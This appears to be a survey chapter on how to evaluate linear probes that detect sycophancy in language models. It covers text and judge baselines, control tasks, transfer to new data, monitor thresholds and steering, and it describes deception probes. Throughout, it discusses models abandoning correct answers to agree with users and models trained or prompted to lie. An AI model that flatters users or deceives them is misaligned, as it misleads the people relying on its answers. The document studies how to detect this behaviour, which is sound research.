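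The study also tried predicting sycophancy from the presence of the word "user", which appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct-reasoning ones. This scored only 50 to 56%. The study concludes that vocabulary can't explain its results, but the TF-IDF scores of 72 to 77% show that vocabulary as a whole is quite informative.

The probes at the end of the prompt reached between 55% and 68%. The natural baseline for them is a text classifier trained on the conversation so far. Some stories and questions are more likely than others to make a model give in, and a probe could reach 68% just by recognising these.

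### AI judges

A language model that reads the conversation and judges it is a stronger text baseline than word counts, because it can follow an argument and usually knows that 18 − 12 is 6. To get an AUROC with few ties, researchers need a graded score from it instead of a yes or no. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave the judge two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. With log-probabilities ℓ_high and ℓ_low for the two, the score is

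1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_low − ℓ_high))

They also fine-tuned language models as classifiers by replacing each model's output layer with a linear classifier and training the whole model on the same examples as the probes. This baseline is demanding because training can change every weight to fit the probe's own labels.

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, a different task from detecting sycophancy. On average, their probes on Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The two largest prompted judges, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, did best. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation because they reused hidden states the model had already computed.

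A probe can be useful as a monitor even if a judge is somewhat more accurate. A judge outperforming the probe is also weak evidence about what the model represents. It shows that a capable reader can infer the label from the text, as expected when the text defines the label, but the label may also be linearly decodable from the model's activations.

A judge isn't an independent baseline if it also made the labels. GPT-5 labelled the replies in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, and a human annotator agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 100. As a baseline on those data, GPT-5 would look almost perfect because it would be scored against its own labels. A judge can also look worse than it is if its instructions define sycophancy differently from the labels. The definitions differed in Bohacek and colleagues' study, which probably lowered the judge's score.

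### The model's own answer probabilities

Researchers can also predict sycophancy from the probability that the model gives to each answer. This is a natural baseline for any probe that reads hidden states before the answer. When the two answers A and B are single tokens, the difference in their log-probabilities is

log p(A) − log p(B) = (u_A − u_B) · LN(h)

where h is the final hidden state, LN the model's last rescaling step, and u_A and u_B the output weights for the two tokens. Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear probe whose weights come with the model. If a trained probe does no better, it may have found only the model's current preference for one answer.

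Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, report that their method consistently beats such a baseline. They first asked the model neutrally whether a given answer to a question was correct, and trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features to tell true answers from false ones. They then had the user propose a wrong answer. The model explained in a few sentences whether the user was right and ended with a fixed verdict line. The hypocrisy gap is

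H = T − F

T is the truth probe's score for the right answer under the neutral question, and F is its average score over the explanation's tokens. Both are standardised. A high H suggests that the model represents the right answer as true but generates an explanation that contradicts it.

The baseline was the log-probability of the verdict that the user is correct minus the log-probability of the opposite verdict. Brackets show 90% bootstrap intervals.

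| Model | Hypocrisy gap, AUROC | Answer probabilities, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) | 0.42 (0.37–0.47) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.50 (0.43–0.56) |

However, the two methods use different information. Shiromani and colleagues read the answer probabilities before the model had written anything, but F averages over everything the model wrote, including the verdict. The verdict line determines the label, so a program that reads that line would get an AUROC of 1. A fair comparison would read the hidden states and the probabilities at the same point, before the verdict.

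The baseline is also unusually weak. In Gemma-2B its AUROC is below 0.5 by more than sampling error is likely to explain, so the model was more likely to side with the user when it had at first leaned the other way. On the same benchmark, but with autoencoders trained for the task, the baseline had the higher AUROC in two of three models, at 0.597 against 0.526 in Gemma-2B and 0.552 against 0.527 in Llama. With fine-tuned autoencoders, the hypocrisy gap reached 0.964 in Gemma-7B, against 0.693 for the baseline, and 0.943 in Mistral-7B, against 0.730.

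Another useful baseline is a simpler version of the method that uses only F, the explanation's score. F had AUROCs of 0.237, 0.468 and 0.361 in the three models. Because H subtracts F, the comparable AUROCs are those for −F: 0.763, 0.532 and 0.639. In Gemma and Llama these are higher than the AUROCs for H, so subtracting F from the neutral score didn't help. The method's success in those two models therefore didn't come from the drop between knowing the truth and arguing against it, which gives the method its name.

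### Untrained networks

A probe's success doesn't show that the model learned the information in training, because even a network with random weights transforms its input in ways a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio saw this with handwritten digits. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why probes are more likely to succeed on random networks as the networks get wider. Each entry of a random network's hidden state is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, including one the network never learned.

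One simulation passed two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network's width reached about 100, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² (the share of variance explained) of nearly 1, about as high as with a trained network.

Results from real image models were less extreme. A linear probe on DINOv3, a vision model with hidden states of 768 entries, predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88. A probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.33. But both probes used a fixed penalty on their weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage because its features vary less. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66, so most of the apparent benefit of training had come from a badly tuned baseline.

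Kutluozen and colleagues propose also predicting the hidden states from the positions, to see how much of the states' variation the positions explain. The share explained was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one, a ratio of about ten, compared with about 1.4 for ordinary probing with a tuned penalty. They conclude that training makes the positions a larger part of the representation, though far from the dominant part. A sycophancy label would probably explain only a tiny share of the variation in a language model's hidden states, because those states also encode the topic, grammar and much else. A low figure would therefore not count against a probe meant for monitoring.

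For a sycophancy probe, the corresponding baseline is a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the language model. The copy encodes no facts about arithmetic or geography, but its hidden states still depend on the words in the text, so a probe on it acts much like a text classifier. If the probe on the trained model beats this baseline, training made the label easier to decode. The trained model may still not represent sycophancy, because training also gives it representations of tone, truth and agreement that the probe could be using.

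### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can gain by memorising labels for words that appear in both the training and the test data. They studied probes for parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The gap between performance on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

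selectivity = performance on real labels − performance on control labels

In a permutation test, researchers shuffle labels across examples, so the probe learns nothing that carries over to the test set and AUROC stays near 0.5. In a control task, each word keeps the same random label in training and testing, so memorising the labels improves the probe's test score.

Suppose a sycophancy dataset contains questions about which country a city is in, and "Germany" appears mostly in false replies. A probe could learn to treat "Germany" as a sign of sycophancy. Holding out cities doesn't prevent this, because a new city can be in the same country. In a control task, researchers would assign each country a random label, apply that label to every reply naming the country, and train the same kind of probe. If the AUROC is 0.97 on the real labels and 0.60 on the control labels, selectivity is the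 difference, 0.37, and memorising countries is unlikely to explain the result. If the control AUROC is 0.95, selectivity is only 0.02, and memorising countries could explain the result.

Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the labels. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can memorise random labels for many countries and still have found a real signal for sycophancy. The better test is then to hold out whole countries. When the training and test sets share no countries, the control AUROC falls to about 0.5, so selectivity adds nothing to the comparison with chance.

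### Testing the gap

Once a probe and a baseline have scored the same test examples, the question is whether the difference between their AUROCs could be due to chance. Looking at whether their separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor test, because both methods tend to find the same examples difficult. The standard error of the difference is

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B

where r is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated samples. The higher the correlation, the smaller the error.

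If the AUROCs for opinion sycophancy in Llama, 0.92 for the probe and 0.84 for the text baseline, came from a single test set with 50 examples per class, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give standard errors of 0.029 and 0.040. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.08 would be −0.02 to 0.18 if the two results were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero. For factual sycophancy, the gap is only 0.03, so the interval would include zero even with that correlation, and detecting the gap would take nearly four times as many examples.

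Researchers can avoid estimating r by using a paired bootstrap, which computes both AUROCs on each resample of the test questions and takes the interval from the differences. Kutluozen and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over scenes. In one of their two drawing styles, the trained model outperformed the untrained one in the reverse prediction by 0.187, with an interval of 0.182 to 0.191.

Two methods can have the same AUROC and still make different mistakes. To find out whether the probe adds anything to the text, researchers can fit a model that uses both scores:

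log-odds of sycophancy = a + b × text score + c × probe score

The scores used to fit this model must come from examples that neither classifier trained on. Otherwise, the classifier that overfitted more will get too much weight. The test is whether the combined model has a higher AUROC than the text score alone on new examples. Suppose both scores have an AUROC of 0.80 and are normally distributed with the same spread in each class. The combined AUROC reaches 0.88 if the scores are independent within each class, but stays at 0.80 if they are identical.

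McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a judge on the cases where the probe was least certain, and found that this could beat either one alone, even when the judge was weaker than the probe. They take this as a sign that the two capture complementary information. But averaging also cancels noise, so combining two text classifiers trained in different ways may also beat either one alone. To check, one can average the judge with a second text classifier instead of the probe and compare the gains.

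### Why the share of the remaining gap misleads

It is tempting to express a probe's advantage as the share of the baseline's shortfall that it removes. With A for the probe's AUROC and B for the baseline's, this is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

For factual sycophancy, the formula gives 25% in Llama, where the probe's AUROC is 0.91 and the baseline's is 0.88, and 33% in Gemma, where they are 0.98 and 0.97. Gemma's probe gets the higher score although its lead over the baseline is a third as large. When B is close to 1, the denominator is tiny, so small errors in the AUROCs change the result a lot. Because the AUROCs are rounded to two decimals, the true figure for Gemma could be anywhere from 0 to 57%, even before sampling error. The formula also assumes that an AUROC of 1 is attainable, which is doubtful when a human annotator disagrees with 12% of the labels. The two AUROCs and an interval for their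 difference are easier to interpret.

### What a tie leaves open

If a probe only matches a text classifier's AUROC, it may be detecting the same words, or it may be detecting a representation of sycophancy that correlates with those words in the test data. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish these possibilities. In Gemma's replies, apologies and capitulation usually occur together, so both kinds of probe would rank the replies in nearly the same order.

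Researchers can reduce the problem when they build the dataset. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-count classifier to remove training examples whose labels could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial". This weakens the text baseline for a good reason, because it leaves fewer shortcuts for the probe to learn.

Researchers can also test the probe on replies whose wording suggests the opposite of their behaviour, such as warm, apologetic corrections and curt capitulations. A classifier that had learned to detect apologies would rank the corrections above the capitulations, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5. A probe that still ranked the capitulations higher would have to be using something other than the apologies.

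## Testing the probe on new data and at a usable threshold

Researchers usually test a probe on examples they set aside at random from its own dataset. This reveals overfitting, but it cannot separate sycophancy from features that accompany it in that dataset, because the same features accompany it in the test examples. Suppose 90% of the sycophantic replies contain an apology and 10% of the others do. A probe that detects only apologies then has an AUROC of

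½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90

on the training examples and about the same on the held-out ones, however many there are. If both classes of a new dataset contain equally many apologies, its AUROC there is 0.5. If the two percentages trade places, it is 0.1.

An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of data from the training data, in the hope that such features no longer accompany sycophancy in the same way.

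### Which shifts to test

| Shift | Training data | Test data | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cities, translations | Arithmetic | Words tied to a subject |
| Wording | "I believe the answer is B" | "I'd be pleased if you said B" | Phrasing of the user's pressure |
| Kind of sycophancy | Accepting false facts | Endorsing opinions | Falsehood of the reply |
| Source of the replies | Templates | The model's own replies | Text the model finds improbable |

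It helps to change one thing at a time, because a drop after several changes doesn't reveal which of them mattered.

A small change in the test data may leave the shortcut in place. Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic test changes the topic but keeps the template of the training data, and their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.879. For their probes for high-stakes situations, which were trained on single synthetic prompts, AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. They conclude that test data should differ from the training data as much as the data the probe will monitor does.

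A probe's AUROC on new data also depends on how much is left out of training. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for rule violations on eleven datasets, four about regulation and seven about unsafe content. When they left out one dataset at a time, the average AUROC on the held-out dataset was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. When they left out all the datasets of one family, it fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48). A classifier based on word counts also averaged 0.728 when one dataset was left out. Transfer to a new dataset therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found more than vocabulary, and the baselines should be tested on the same held-out data as the probe.

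The hardest shift for a probe may be from staged to natural behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a similar shift with lie detectors. Its detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were only prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. Bajwa and Poesio have not tested their sycophancy probes on this shift, since their arithmetic replies are also templates.

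### From false facts to opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, varies the kind of sycophancy and keeps much else the same. Factual conversations open with a false claim from the user, and the others open with a strong opinion. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 openings of each kind, including the assistant's first correction or disagreement. The user then made a stock objection, and the model's own reply counted as sycophantic if it accepted the false claim or endorsed the opinion.

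The researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each model and kind of sycophancy. They trained one probe on factual sycophancy, one on opinion sycophancy and one on half of each dataset. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
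| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues compare each probe's scores on two test sets, but one set may be harder than the other. Comparing two probes on the same test set is safer. On opinions, the probe trained on facts scores lower than the probe trained on opinions, by 0.02 in Gemma and 0.31 in Llama. On facts, the probe trained on opinions scores lower, by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. With only about 100 test examples per seed, the 0.02 gap could easily be noise, but the 0.31 gap is unlikely to be.

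The study concludes that Gemma represents the two kinds in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately. The cosine similarity between the mean-difference directions for the two kinds is consistent with this, at 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

Wording could produce the same pattern. In the Gemma examples printed in the study, replies about opinions use much the same stock phrases as replies about facts, both when the model gives in and when it doesn't. That may be why Gemma's probes transfer so well, since counting words does nearly as well as the probes within each kind of reply. The study reports the word counter only within each kind, so training it on one and testing it on the other would be an informative control. If the word counter also transferred in Gemma and failed in Llama, the difference between the models could lie in their vocabulary. The study acknowledges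 that features unrelated to sycophancy probably remain in the data.

The combined probe may also have succeeded either by finding one direction that works for both factual and opinion conversations or by adding two unrelated directions. Suppose the hidden state contains a signal f that varies only in factual conversations and a signal o that varies only in opinion conversations. The score f + o then separates the classes in both datasets, while a probe trained on facts alone uses only f and gets an AUROC of 0.5 on opinions. This distinction doesn't matter for a monitor, and training on both kinds of conversation is clearly the better choice for Llama.

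### What a drop in AUROC can mean

To interpret a drop in AUROC on new data, researchers need a reference probe trained on that data. If the reference probe also does badly, the new labels may be noisy or the signal may be weak at that layer. In Llama, the reference probes reach AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92, so noisy labels and a weak signal don't explain the poor transfer.

The model may then represent the two behaviours along separate directions, or the probe may have learned a feature that accompanied sycophancy only in the training data. A feature may also correlate with sycophancy in both datasets but with opposite signs, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 on half the new topics and 0.1 on the other half, the average is 0.5. Because an average can hide strong effects in this way, it is best to report each dataset separately.

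In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found failures to transfer and a reversed sign. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones in five areas, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and events in fiction. The probes transferred well among the five areas but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying.

The researchers collected sycophantic lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking them again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred an answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own, using the same biography and question within each pair. A probe trained on these pairs scored above 0.95 on new pairs, and a probe trained on all the areas together did well in every area.

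A probe trained on one area can miss a direction common to every area. Ying and colleagues therefore infer that poor transfer does not rule out such a direction. The inference is sound, although their joint probe could be adding up separate signals rather than finding a common direction.

The reversed sign appeared when they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset a true statement violates the instruction, so they labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

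They also measured how similar the probes' directions were. For weights w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data's hidden states, they used

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity gives directions along which the hidden states hardly vary as much weight as any others, so the cosine of −0.11 in Llama is weaker evidence for separate representations than the transfer results are.

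Further training of a model can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes for four of the areas had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had learned only to predict text. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. A probe that passes an out-of-distribution test on one version of a model therefore needs testing again on the next version.

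An even wider shift is the one from sycophancy to lying, which *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* examines.

### The warning from negated sentences

Research on truth probes has shown how a simple change can expose a shortcut. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA-30B as it read true and false statements. Following earlier work, they used small neural networks instead of linear probes. Networks trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy, depending on the layer, so they appeared to transfer successfully.

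The researchers then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. One such feature could be whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do. Negating a sentence reverses its truth but leaves that feature unchanged, which would explain an accuracy below 50%.

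The model can also contribute to the failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear and non-linear probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues argue that weaker models themselves represent truth inconsistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe with no signal reaches that about half the time. *Truth is Universal*, also written in response to the negation failures, reported a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

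A similar test for a sycophancy probe would have the user deny the right answer ("I don't think 18 − 12 is 6") instead of asserting a wrong one.

### No single probe for deception

Training on a broader definition does not necessarily solve the problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma-2-9B-it, using factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They varied the instruction to target different kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment or lying under pressure, then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

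A probe with the standard instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because each probe was chosen by its test result. In a fairer check on new data for 16 kinds of deception, the probe for the matching kind beat the standard one in 12 cases.

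On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993. A near-perfect score on held-out examples is therefore very weak evidence of how well another probe for nominally the same behaviour will do.

The standard probe's AUROC was 0.374 on one dataset, which covers lies about facts the model knows. In one of the dataset's scenarios, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about software faults as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to departures from what the role requires, which would make honesty look deceptive in a role that calls for lying.

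They advise deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it. The Llama results support the same approach for sycophancy. A probe for endorsed opinions needs opinions in its training data, and its AUROC on flattery is unknown until someone measures it.

### From AUROC to alarms

A monitor needs a threshold, usually a strict one, because most replies it checks are harmless. Bajwa and Poesio therefore also report the share of sycophantic replies that each probe detects at a 1% false-positive rate.

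| Probe on the last token | Test data | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Training domains | 0.976 | 86.2% |
| Logistic regression | Training domains | 0.975 | 85.9% |
| Mean difference | Arithmetic | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Logistic regression | Arithmetic | 0.847 | 5.2% |

On arithmetic, the two probes' AUROCs differed by only 0.032, but one probe detected almost four times as many sycophantic replies as the other. The attention probe had a higher AUROC (0.861) than logistic regression on the last token but detected slightly fewer sycophantic replies (5.0%).

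AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a 1% false-positive rate because the part of the ROC curve up to that rate contributes at most 0.01 to the area. If both classes' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.847 would correspond to catching 25% and 19% of sycophantic replies. The logistic-regression probe does far worse, so it must give a small number of non-sycophantic arithmetic replies very high scores.

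The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common sycophancy is. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 replies and 5% of them are sycophantic. There are 500 sycophantic replies and 9,500 others, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces 95 false alarms. The correct alarms are

mean difference: 0.200 × 500 = 100, and 100 / (100 + 95) = 51%

logistic regression: 0.052 × 500 = 26, and 26 / (26 + 95) = 21%

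With the first probe, about half the alarms are correct and 400 sycophantic replies go unnoticed. With the second, about four in five alarms are false and 474 go unnoticed. In general, if a share π of replies is sycophantic, T is the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are correct = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
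|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% |
| 5% | 51% | 21% |
| 30% | 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% | 84% |

The last row corresponds to the test set, which has 500 examples per class. Reporting the share of alarms that are correct on a balanced test set will therefore make a monitor look much better than it would be in use. How often a model gives in varies widely, even within one model. In Baez and colleagues' data before balancing, Gemma-3-12B gave in during 74.0% of the factual conversations with a clear outcome and 25.9% of the opinion ones.

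These estimates are also imprecise. With 500 non-sycophantic examples, a false-positive rate of 1% means five false alarms, and a 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the first probe still catches 20% of sycophantic examples, the share of its alarms that are correct at a base rate of 5% could be anywhere from 31% to 76%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the mix of non-sycophantic replies. Suppose genuine agreements make up 30% of the comparison class and cause all five false alarms. The false-positive rate among them is then 3.3%. If 90% of the non-sycophantic replies in real use are genuine agreements, the overall false-positive rate is 3%, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 51% to 26%.

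### Why thresholds fail on new data

The 1% threshold in these calculations comes from the arithmetic examples' own labels. In practice, it has to come from earlier data, and it may not fit the new data even when AUROC stays the same.

If something about the new data, such as a longer conversation or a different system prompt, adds the same vector δ to every hidden state, each probe score w·h becomes

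w·(h + δ) = w·h + w·δ

If new data shift every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change, but the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.879, and the threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 1%. If the new data raise every score by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 9%. When 5% of replies are sycophantic, the probe then raises more than five times as many alarms as before, and only 27% of them are correct. If the new data instead lower every score by one standard deviation, the probe detects only 5% of sycophantic replies.

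*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports such a failure. The researchers trained a probe on multiple-choice conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then kept its weights and threshold fixed while they changed the pressure. The figures are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, measured on prewritten replies.

| User's pressure | Accuracy | AUROC |
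|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 99.4% | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrase | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| Objection after the model has answered | 50.8% | 0.786 |
| Argument for the wrong answer | 51.8% | 0.752 |

A separate set of questions gave much the same results. Under the new kinds of pressure, the probe ranks more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly, so Shapira and colleagues overstate its performance when they say that it still ranks replies correctly and only the threshold fails. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of only about 71% for the objections and 68% for the arguments, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy.

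The test also changed both the kind of pressure and the length of the conversation. The training conversations had a single user message, while both new kinds of pressure came after the model had already answered. The extra turns may have shifted the scores regardless of what the user said in them.

Researchers can check whether a probe's scores shift between datasets by comparing its average AUROC within datasets with a pooled AUROC, computed on all the scores together. The pooled AUROC also compares sycophantic replies in one dataset with harmless replies in another, so it falls if the datasets' scores differ in level. *Latent Undertow* (2026) made this comparison for another detection task, retraining the probe with a different one of 29 datasets left out each time. A small neural-network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets and a pooled AUROC of 0.747. Some of that gap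 may come from the retraining, since separately trained probes can put their scores on different scales.

Even after scores are turned into probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 can mean different things on two datasets. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' probabilities matched the observed frequencies reasonably well on some datasets and poorly on others, and mostly understated the stakes.

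The most direct remedy is to set the threshold using labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run. In Sadhu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, had an AUROC of 0.908 on regulatory cases. At its built-in threshold, its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.158. Choosing a new threshold using ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.804 without changing the model or its AUROC.

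Ten pairs are far too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, because that threshold depends on the rare harmless replies with the highest scores. With 10,000 harmless examples, the 95% interval for a measured rate of 1% is about 0.8–1.2%. If labeling that many is impractical, the people running the monitor can flag a fixed share of replies, such as the highest-scoring 1% each week. This keeps their workload steady when the scores shift, and they can estimate how many alarms are correct by reading the flagged replies.

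## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can rank replies correctly on new data even if the model never uses the information the probe decodes. Whether the model uses that information matters for explaining sycophancy and for reducing it by changing hidden states.

### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can read information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A classifier still predicted the tense of new sentences from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same kind of network was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses, the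 classifier's accuracy was 82.9%.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly the same for the two kinds of training. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a classifier could detect it from the network's vectors with accuracy well above chance.

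A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so it is even more likely to encode things that a particular reply doesn't depend on. Its hidden states might encode that 18 − 12 is not 5 without this affecting whether the model agrees with the user.

### Steering, removing and silencing

To steer a model with a probe, researchers add the probe's direction w to the hidden states at a chosen strength α:

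h′ = h + α w/‖w‖

If the model uses the direction, a positive α should make it more sycophantic and a negative α less. For example, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked that their direction could both increase and decrease sycophancy before using it to score training data.

Researchers can also remove the direction:

h′ = h − (h·w) w/‖w‖²

The score w·h′ is then 0 for every hidden state, so later layers can no longer use differences along w.

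A third method intervenes on attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. Each head's own weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Researchers can silence a head by setting its vector to zero, or patch it by substituting the vector it produced on another prompt.

Any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so these experiments need controls. The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction for answer correctness had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for one perpendicular to the learned direction. For heads, the control is to silence the same number of other heads, preferably ones with outputs of similar size.

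A random direction is a fairly weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any particular direction is typically about 0.016, so it barely overlaps with anything the model represents. A direction for tone or general agreement would be a stricter control, because it might change sycophancy as much as the probe's direction does.

### A 99.6% probe that barely steers

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, by Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, shows that probing and steering can give very different results. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The user then replied with a challenge such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and the model answered again. An exchange counted as sycophantic if the first answer was right and the second wrong.

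The researchers trained separate probes on each layer's residual stream, each layer's MLP output, and each attention head's output. In Gemma, the residual-stream probe at layer 15 reached 99.6% accuracy. The paper doesn't specify which token the probes read, so this figure is hard to interpret. In the example it gives, the sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies," and the other reply begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". A probe that read any of the reply could classify such examples by their wording. That would also explain why accuracy was already high in the early layers.

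In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used similar challenges but probed the last token before the second answer. Their best cross-validated AUROC was only 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. These models are smaller than Genadi's, so token position may not explain the whole difference.

Genadi and colleagues then steered each model against sycophancy with the probes' weights. For Gemma they report:

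| Intervention | Right before challenge | Right after challenge | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 51.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Probe directions, selected heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Random directions, heads | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

Accuracy after the challenge should be compared with accuracy before it, since a model unaffected by the challenge would score the same both times. Without intervention, Gemma's accuracy fell by 9.8 points after the challenge. With the instruction it fell by 14.7 points, so although the instruction made the model more accurate, it did not make it less sycophantic. Steering the selected heads reduced the drop to 1.2 points.

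Even this comparison overstates how much steering reduces sycophancy, because accuracy after the challenge also rises when the model corrects answers that were wrong at first. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, the unsteered model abandoned 35 of 86 right answers and corrected 19 wrong ones, while the model with residual-stream steering abandoned 35 of 85 and corrected 27. The whole gain in accuracy, from 42.6% to 46.9%, therefore came from extra corrections rather than from abandoning fewer right answers.

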